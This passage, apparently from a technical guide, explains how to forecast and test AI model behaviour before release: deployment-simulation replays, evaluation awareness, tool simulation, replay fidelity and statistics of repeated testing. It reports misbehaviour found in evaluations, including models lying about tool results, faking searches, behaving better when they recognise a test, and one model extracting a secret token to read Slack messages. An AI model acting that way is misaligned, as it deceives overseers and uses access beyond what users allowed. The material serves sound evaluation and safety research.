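OpenAI published a large-scale version of this method, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. The part that stays fixed is called the prefix.
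2. Have the candidate model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list of tracked behaviours, fix a grading procedure for each behaviour, and use the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

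The forecast for behaviour $c$ is

$$\hat r_c(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_c(h_i, y_i)$$

where $X$ is the candidate model, $Y$ is the model whose conversations supply the prefixes, $h_i$ is a prefix and $y_i$ is the reply that $X$ writes to it. The grader $G_c$, a language model with fixed instructions, returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. If the shop ran tonight's candidate notes on 20,000 prefixes and the grader flagged 60 replies for unrequested refunds, the forecast would be 0.3% of replies.

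This kind of replay tests a single reply from one frozen version of the system. It could screen a candidate update to an adaptive system, but the update rule never runs during the test. The statistical replay estimator could track an algorithm as it learned because the log contained a real rating whenever the algorithm's choice matched the recorded one. A newly written reply has no rating, so the shop's rewriting program would have nothing to learn from. To test next month's notes this way, the shop would first have to produce them in a simulation.

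Generating only one reply also limits what the replay can test within a conversation, because the customer's next recorded message answers the old assistant. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but that may not hold for failures that build up over a conversation. If a customer argues for six messages, the candidate sees all six, but the refusals between them are the old assistant's, so the replay can't show whether the candidate would have given in at the third message.

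### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

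They compared these forecasts with two simpler methods. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

The comparison between Deployment Simulation and Challenging Prompts covered nine types of content across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any of the models and so couldn't indicate a direction. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten. For the 14 smaller changes, the methods did about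 equally well, with eight and nine correct.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Confirmation hacking" means the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, and "calculator hacking" means it uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
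|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's median error was a factor of 1.5 across the three releases it forecast. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2 also gave a median error of about 1.5.

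The formal comparison scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the observed share $\hat\theta$, with lower scores being better:

$$L(p) = -\left[\hat\theta \ln p + (1 - \hat\theta) \ln(1 - p)\right]$$

Deployment Simulation scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. Common behaviours affect the average most. Deployment Simulation did better on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts by nearly the same amount, and its error on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. The test gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence of an overall advantage.

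Williams and colleagues point out that their forecasts were closer than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with three of the other nine. This is weaker support than it appears, because the no-change assumption is bound to do badly when rates change, and a tester doesn't know in advance which rates will.

The researchers registered their predictions and tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes that had favoured Deployment Simulation. They had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts and entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

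Fixing the first mistake raised the p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. That is still below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say the result no longer counts as confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcome. Fixing the second mistake turned a small average advantage over the no-change assumption (p = 0.20) into a small disadvantage.

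The forecast will also look accurate against the observed rates if the graders consistently overlook a behaviour, because the same graders label both sets of replies and will miss it in both.

### Where the errors came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release, which lets them split the error into two parts:

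$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old prefixes, by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations with those to prefixes from its own. The second measures how closely the replay environment reproduces the product, by comparing replayed replies with real ones from the same model. The two errors can partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

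The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. The prefixes mattered less, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 offered users similar abilities, and a release that people use in new ways could change the prefixes much more.

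Before it relies on a forecast, the shop can run the same check by replaying last week's conversations with last week's notes. The grader should flag about the same share of replies as in the real conversations. Replaying the same prefixes with both the old and the new notes also removes some of the environment's bias from the comparison, because the bias affects both.

### Failures too rare to appear

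The automated search for new misbehaviour has only one known success, which is finding calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers knew of in these releases. The search found it when they later ran the search on a simulated deployment. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is little evidence of how well the search would find a rare behaviour.

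As with the simulated months, a failure with probability $p$ per reply has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of never appearing in $n$ independent replays, which is about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies ($p = 10^{-7}$) has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1 million replays ($n = 10^6$), since $e^{-np} = e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs $\ln 20 / p$, or about 30 million, replays.

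OpenAI says the lower limit of its experiments is about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one failure on average, and 37% of samples that size would contain none. Roughly 200,000 conversations are available from each of the three earlier releases. If each conversation had one reply, the shop would have such a failure about once every 20 days.

Replaying each prefix several times is an easy way to increase $n$, but it helps only with failures that depend on randomness in the model's output. If a failure also needs an unusual conversation, the log has to contain one. A better approach, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions, is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure occurs only in the 1% of conversations that mention weapons. Its rate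 in those conversations is one in 100,000, so 1 million replays of them would produce about ten failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 gives the overall rate.

This works only if the tester guesses correctly where the failures are, and it can't reveal failures involving a new ability that nobody could have used in the old conversations. To find those, the developer depends on red-teaming before release and monitoring live use.

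### Replay by outside auditors

Auditors outside the company don't have its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used the results to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

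*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations took place before anyone had encountered the behaviour. But individual forecasts could be far off, and the range covering 95% of them included errors of up to about 11-fold.

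Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error increased most, roughly tripling, for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without seeing the model's reasoning.

WildChat is much less suitable for agents, and an auditor shouldn't use it to forecast how an agent with tools will behave. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected to agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task. That figure must be a different kind of average from the 3.6-fold error, since those six make up most of the misaligned behaviours.

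Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and their order was almost identical in both rankings. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 and GPT-5.4 are both OpenAI models and could both be biased toward OpenAI's style.

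### Whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can distort a forecast if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Second, a monitor checked the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people or programs would oversee or grade the model.

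The separate copy classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluations, such as coding benchmarks and mathematics exams. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of alignment tests. On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

These results are good evidence that replayed transcripts look like real use, but weaker evidence that the model treats a replay as real while writing. In the first measure, a different copy of the model judges a finished transcript, and the other two count only thoughts the model writes down. Replays can also easily look more real than ordinary evaluations, because the classifier relied heavily on obvious signs of testing, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

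GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations in this experiment, whereas a new model continues conversations that another model began and might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The shop would have the same problem if tonight's notes told the assistant never to offer vouchers but the prefix showed it offering one.

### Tools whose contents have changed

An assistant with tools is harder to replay, because its reply may depend on files, accounts and websites that have changed since the original conversation. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each call can change what the next one returns. Giving an untested model access to the live systems would avoid this problem but risk the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

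A common compromise lets the agent read live information but fakes every tool that changes something. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes such a system for customer-service agents. The system ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught faulty tool calls, but it did not test lasting changes or side effects. In the shop, this kind of test could show that the assistant requested a £40 refund, but it would miss the order system paying that refund twice.

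Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could return the recorded result if the new model made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands;
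- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real session and the simulated one in random order and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The simulator fooled it 11.6% of the time without help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in the real sessions.

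The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against judges of the same kind, while also trying to improve the judge. The score shows that this judge couldn't tell the difference, but a different judge might be able to. A plausible result can also be wrong. If the simulator reports that a file has 200 lines when it has 20, the judge may not notice, but the agent's next step may change.

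Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. In one Astra run, a user asked the model to find the cause of duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages.

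The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Excluding every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness increased the reduction from 53% to 57%.

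That check covers only awareness the model expressed, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs in its own test scenarios. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI's replay is better evidence because expressed awareness was much rarer, but it can't rule out that Astra behaved better because it recognised the simulation.

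### After the first different action

Reusing the recorded tool results is much cheaper. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) calls this "mock replay". Its example is an agent that investigated a database failure by checking the network, the database servers and the system logs. A new model receives the same results at each step, and the developer checks whether it reaches the same diagnosis. However, the new model may try to check something else, for which the record has no result. Vispute and Kadam have outlined an evaluation but not yet published its results.

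*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon this happens. The study had two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 14 billion weights, fix real software faults. It rebuilt the files as they stood 30% or 70% of the way through a run and let the other model continue. As a control, it also let the original model continue from the same point. The table shows the average share of the remaining recorded actions that matched before the first difference.

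| Model before and after the switch | Switch at 30% | Switch at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Small, then large | 3% | 34% |
| Small throughout (control) | 27% | 63% |
| Large, then small | 8% | 39% |
| Large throughout (control) | 74% | 86% |

After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs differed at the first action. From then on, the recorded results no longer matched what the new run was doing. In the controls, the same model also often failed to repeat itself, even though both models ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choice. A tester who skipped the control would attribute all of the difference to the new model.

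Gonuguntla also tried to predict from the logs whether a switched run would succeed. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and these models were weak, solving at most 3% of the tasks on their own. The evidence that actions diverge is much stronger, because each figure in the table is based on roughly 90 runs. Once the new model takes a different action, the old log can no longer supply its tool results, but the new model isn't necessarily worse, since a different action can still lead to an equally good repair.

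### Turning an incident into a test

A record is still useful if developers replay only the parts they haven't changed. Chawla and Koul (2026) call this cut-point replay in *Chronicle*. Their program saves the input and output every time an agent calls a model, uses a tool or decides what to do next. During a test, the developer chooses which of these steps return their recorded output and which run live with new code.

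One of their six example incidents would be familiar to the shop. An agent issues a refund and uses the order number as the amount. The developer adds a cap to the refund tool and then tests it in three steps:

1. The test returns the model's recorded request, including the wrong amount.
2. The refund tool runs live in a safe environment with the new code.
3. The test passes only if the cap blocks the refund.

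For all six incidents, the original code failed the tests, while the corrected version and harmless edits to it passed. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Cut-point replay detected 51 of them. A test that returned every recorded output detected none, because it never ran the tool.

Of the 141 changes that went undetected, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 altered details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of them let the recorded unsafe action through. The tests are therefore good at preventing the same incident from recurring but provide little evidence about similar ones. To test for those, the shop would want recordings of several wrong refunds, including one just above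 the cap.

All six examples are short and use scripted answers in place of a live model. This matters for an adaptive system because, as long as the model's request comes from the record, the test will give the same result whatever is in the shop's notes. To test tonight's notes, the shop has to run the model live at that point and repeat the test several times, since the answers will vary. If the agent then makes more or fewer recorded calls than before, Chronicle stops with an error instead of continuing on a record that no longer fits. It doesn't detect a change in only the order of the calls.

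### Checking that a replay reproduces the run

Before using a recorded failure to test a fix, a developer needs to know that the replay recreates it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this on 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email, music and payments. They reran the agent's saved code without calling a model. They counted a run as reproduced if its printed output, database changes and final test results all matched the originals in two separate attempts.

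With the documented settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When the researchers reset the random-number generator to the same value before every step, 68 passed. Most of the additional failures under the documented settings came from differences in printed text about when login tokens expired. When the researchers compared only the databases and test results, 66 runs passed with the documented settings and 70 passed with the resets.

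The right comparison depends on what the developer wants to do next. Ignoring an expiry time is reasonable when the same code runs regardless of what it prints, but a live model reads the text and might react to it.

Even the strictest check missed some differences. In one case, two reconstructions of the same run passed every check and had identical database contents. When the researchers had both send the same password-reset request, they returned the same response but stored different reset codes, because their random-number generators were in different states. Setting the generators to the same value removed the difference.

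The same two reconstructions also differed in their login tokens: one received a new token at each login, while the other received the same token each time. After both logged out, the first could still use an earlier token to add a row to the playlist data, but the second could not, because logging out had cancelled its only token. This is one selected case from an old version of one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such problems are.

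When the shop records a failed refund, it should save the random seed, login tokens and time along with the notes and order data. After restoring the run, it can try a harmless extra step, such as adding a comment to the order, and check that the order system stores the right data.

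## Errors from reusing the same tests on every update

Once the shop has a probe set and a working replay, it can test every candidate update the same way. Each test may be sound by itself, but the results become less reliable as the shop bases more decisions on them. A candidate can win by chance on those particular questions, and declines too small to fail the gate can add up over many nights.

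### The best of many candidates

Suppose the rewriting program produces 100 versions of the notes in one night, and each would handle 80% of conversations correctly. The shop tests each version on 500 questions. The scores vary by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} \approx 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. The shop picks the version with the highest score.

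For $N$ independent scores, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation of how far the top one lies above the truth, measured in standard errors:

$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, $\gamma$ is about 0.577 and $e$ is about 2.718. For $N = 100$ the result is $0.423 \times 2.33 + 0.577 \times 2.68 \approx 2.5$. The winning notes should therefore score about 84.5%, although they are no better than the other 99.

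This error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.57 standard errors for ten to about 3.2 for 1,000. Using more questions reduces it, but the shop would need about 10,000 questions to bring the expected error for 100 candidates down to one point. The formula assumes that the scores vary independently. Versions that differ by only a few sentences tend to pass and fail the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the error is half as large. For a single choice, the simplest remedy is to score the winner again on new questions, as with the simulated network configurations.

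Investment firms have the same problem with backtests, which run a trading strategy on old prices. They often measure success by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the variability of its returns. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries 45 independent strategies with no merit can expect the best to show an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. Analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried, so investors can't tell how much of a published result is luck.

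### The probability of backtest overfitting

A researcher who kept the results of every trial can estimate how often the selection goes wrong. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) define this as the chance that the candidate with the best score on one part of the data falls below the median of all candidates on the rest. If the shop has scored its 100 versions on 16 days of recorded conversations, the calculation works as follows:

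1. Put the scores in a table with one column per version, and divide the rows into 16 blocks, one per day.
2. List every way of choosing eight of the 16 blocks. There are 12,870.
3. For each choice, find the version with the best score on those eight days.
4. Rank that version among all 100 on the other eight days, with 100 as the best rank, and divide the rank by 101.
5. Count the share of choices for which the result is below one half.

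That share is the estimated probability of overfitting. Each set of eight days is used once for selection and once for checking, so the estimate doesn't depend on one lucky split of the data.

Bailey and colleagues demonstrated their method for estimating the probability of overfitting on two artificial price series of 1,000 days. In each, they searched 8,800 trading rules that differed in when in the month to buy or sell, how long to hold the position and when to cut losses. One series was a pure random walk, in which no rule could work. The best rule still had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, but the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. In the other series, which contained a real monthly pattern, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher, but the estimated probability of overfitting was only 13%.

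Their other tests are harder to interpret because the researchers adjusted each series so that its average over the whole period was exactly zero. A strategy that averaged above zero in one half therefore had to average below zero in the other. With 100 worthless strategies, the method gave a probability close to 1, but the answer should be about 0.5 for candidates that are equally good and vary independently. The simulations used to check the method's accuracy contained the same adjustment.

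A high value also doesn't prove that the chosen candidate is bad. If all 100 versions of the notes are equally good, the winner will fall below the median about half the time, and using it does no harm as long as nobody believes its score. A low value can mislead too, because leaving failed candidates out of the table biases the estimate, as does adding hopeless ones to make the winner look good. Bailey and colleagues warn against choosing candidates by this probability, because the search would then overfit to it as well.

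The method works better for choosing among many versions on one night than for a long series of updates. When a search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, only its final result should go in the table. Ninety nightly rewrites, each building on the last, are closer to one long search than to 90 separate trials.

A related correction raises the standard that the winner has to meet. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, adjust for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal curve. In outline, the corrected figure is

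$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR} - SR_0}{\text{standard error of } \widehat{SR}}\right), \qquad SR_0 = \sigma_{SR}\, E[\max\nolimits_N]$$

where $\widehat{SR}$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio, $\sigma_{SR}$ is the spread of the ratios across all trials, and $SR_0$ is the ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to reach. The function $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability.

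The shop can apply the same idea to its scores. Suppose the old notes are known to score 80% and the best of 100 candidates scores 86%. The difference is 3.4 standard errors, which would be very strong evidence if the shop had tested only one candidate. But the best of 100 would be expected to score 84.5% by luck alone. The remaining 1.5 points are less than one standard error, and the corrected figure is about 0.80 instead of 0.9996.

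### Small losses that add up

Suppose the gate accepts any notes that score at most one point below the previous night's. Let $q_t$ be the quality of the notes on night $t$ and $m$ the permitted loss. Then

$$q_t \ge q_{t-1} - m \text{ on every night} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_T \ge q_0 - Tm$$

If $m$ is one point, notes that start at 90% could fall to 60% in 30 nights without failing the gate. If the shop instead compares every candidate with the original notes, quality can never fall below 89%, apart from measurement error.

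A series of drugs, each almost as good as the last, can end with one much worse than the first. Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined the same risk after the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update machine-learning medical software under plans agreed in advance.

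The simulated software decides whether a patient has a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A candidate had to show that it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other, except under the policies that approved everything or nothing. The table gives average final specificity and sensitivity, in that order, over 50 runs of two simulations.

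| Policy | Compares a candidate with | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve and decline in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, rejects all updates | 78.7%, 78.8% | 69.7%, 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing, approves all updates | No better than chance | 71.2%, 71.1% |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.9%, 71.5% | 80.1%, 80.1% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.8%, 77.9% | 74.9%, 74.9% |
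| BAC | Every approved version | 78.1%, 77.8% | 79.9%, 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 78.2%, 77.7% | 79.9%, 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. The Reset policy approved almost nine updates on average. Each was an acceptable trade-off compared with the version before it, but together they lowered both measures by about seven points. The policies that kept the first version in the comparison lost about one point.

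The second simulation exposed the weakness of a fixed reference. The first version was poor, and proposals improved for 15 rounds before alternating between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline kept approving the declining versions because they were still better than the original. The shop would have the same problem if its notes improved from 90% to 96%, because the next night's notes could score 89% and still pass. Comparing each candidate with every approved version, as BAC and BABR do, protects later gains as well:

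$$q_T \ge \max_{s<T} q_s - m$$

This protection delays real improvements. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the approved version on both measures, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 80%, but specificity averaged over the whole run was 79.0% under Blind, 77.0% under Reset and 75.3% under BAC. The delay had a larger effect when proposals came from retraining on a growing set of patients, where average sensitivity was 92.2% under Blind and 82.5% under BAC. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies control bio-creep without a substantial loss. The final scores support that conclusion better than these averages do.

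### An error budget across updates

Even when a test uses the right reference for comparison, a bad candidate can pass by luck because of sampling error. If each of 15 bad candidates has a 5% chance of passing, the expected number of wrong approvals is 0.75. BAC, short for "bad approval count", keeps this expected number below a chosen limit within a moving window. Feng and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 over 15 rounds. Each test uses up a portion of the limit equal to its chance of approving a bad candidate, and that portion becomes available again when the test leaves the window.

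If the shop divided the budget equally among 15 nights, each gate could have at most a 1.3% chance of passing a bad candidate. To keep an 80% chance of recognising a good one, the shop would need about 50% more test cases per night than at the usual 5% level. Because the budget keeps renewing, it could still allow about one bad approval over 90 nights. A budget that never renewed would prevent this, but it would eventually run so low that hardly any improvement could pass.

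Comparing each candidate with all earlier versions doesn't require dividing the budget further. The gate tests the candidate against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can be approved only by passing a comparison it should fail, and the first such comparison already limits that risk. BABR, the "bad approval and benchmark ratios" policy, works similarly but adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the last proven improvement. A developer who continues to make real improvements can therefore keep updating faster.

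These guarantees assume that the ranking of versions stays roughly constant. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking change in cycles, average specificity was lower under BAC (68.7%) than with no updates (71.1%), because bad versions looked good at certain moments. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. The shop should also count every look at the results against the budget, including repeated checks on live traffic.

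### The price of fresh test data

An error budget limits how often a bad candidate passes by luck, but it works only if the candidates haven't been fitted to the test. Feng and colleagues ensure this by testing each candidate only on patients observed after it was proposed. The shop could likewise use new questions every night and test both the old and the new notes on them, so that an easier set of questions isn't mistaken for an improvement in the notes.

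Running new questions can be expensive for agents that do long tasks. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Detecting a one-point drop would take about 100 times as many runs. Simple agents cost far less to test, and the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. For an assistant that writes short replies, the larger cost may be having people grade them.

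Suppose the shop wants every score over 90 nights to be within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence for the whole period. By the inequality used earlier for simulations, it needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(2 \times 90 / 0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}638$$

new cases each night, or about 147,000 over the quarter.

### The reusable holdout

If the shop keeps the same hidden test set and the rewriting program sees its scores, the program can gradually fit the notes to that set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large this effect can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 20,000 records with 10,000 measurements each and labelled every record by a virtual coin toss, so no program could predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half of the records for training and held out the rest.

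The simulated analyst kept measurements that seemed related to the label in both the training half and the held-out half of the data, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier had a measured accuracy of over 63% on both halves, but only 50% on new records. The analyst never trained on the held-out records in the usual sense, but had used them to decide which measurements to keep.

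Their remedy, Thresholdout, places a program between the developer and the held-out cases:

1. The program calculates a candidate's average score on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, adjusted by a little random noise, it reports the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out score with random noise added, and reduces a budget by one.
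4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering and the developer needs a new held-out set.

When the two scores agree, the developer learns only that they are close. When they disagree, the noise hides the influence of any single case, which makes it hard to fit a candidate to particular cases. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing individual records. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that some information still leaks each time the program corrects an overfitted score, which is why the budget is necessary. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout reported an accuracy within about four points of the true 50%. When 20 of the measurements carried a real signal, the analyst could still find a useful classifier.

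The proof requires far more data than the experiment did. For $m$ questions, at most $B$ corrections, an error of at most $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\beta$, one version of the theorem requires a held-out set of size

$$n \ge \frac{1536\, B \ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

With 90 nights, ten corrections, a five-point error and 95% confidence, the method's formula gives about 55 million cases, compared with 147,000 if the shop used new cases every night. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 held-out records and looser settings. Because $n$ grows only with the logarithm of $m$, the method would eventually need less data than new test sets, but by these formulas only after about 32,000 questions.

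A simpler scheme from the same paper, SparseValidate, suits a nightly gate better. The gate answers only "pass" or "fail", and the developer replaces the test set after a fixed number of failures. If the shop replaces it after the third failure, every candidate tested on that set follows a history with at most two failures. Over 90 nights there are only 121,575 such histories, so the answers can steer the rewriting program in only that many ways. Allowing for all of them gives

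$$n = \frac{\ln(2 \times 121{,}575 / 0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 3{,}080$$

The shop could then use 3,080 cases for up to 90 nights with the same five-point margin. A one-point margin would require about 77,000 cases. These figures hold only if the rewriting program learns nothing else about the test. They would no longer hold, for example, if an employee read the failed cases and added a hint to the notes.

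### When the model has already seen the answers

A test on past events has a further problem if the model's training data include the outcomes. A language model asked to forecast an election from two years ago may reproduce the result from its training data. The usual check compares scores on events before and after the training cutoff. A large drop after the cutoff is supposed to indicate leakage.

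Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that better performance on earlier questions is an unreliable sign that a model has seen the answers. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after the training cutoff, and four still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. Events soon after the cutoff are easier to forecast because a model knows more about conditions near that date.

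One experiment measured leakage directly by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's text included news-style documents stating the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other's had those outcomes removed. Each forecast's score was the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

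With no documents about a question, the two copies did equally well. One document improved the score of the copy that had seen outcomes by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The effect was much larger on hard questions. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

A small amount of memory can have a large effect because the score squares the error. Suppose the honest forecast is $p$, the outcome is $y$, and leakage moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards $y$. The remaining error is $(1-w)(p-y)$, so the score improves by

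$$(p-y)^2 - (1-w)^2(p-y)^2 = (p-y)^2\, w(2-w)$$

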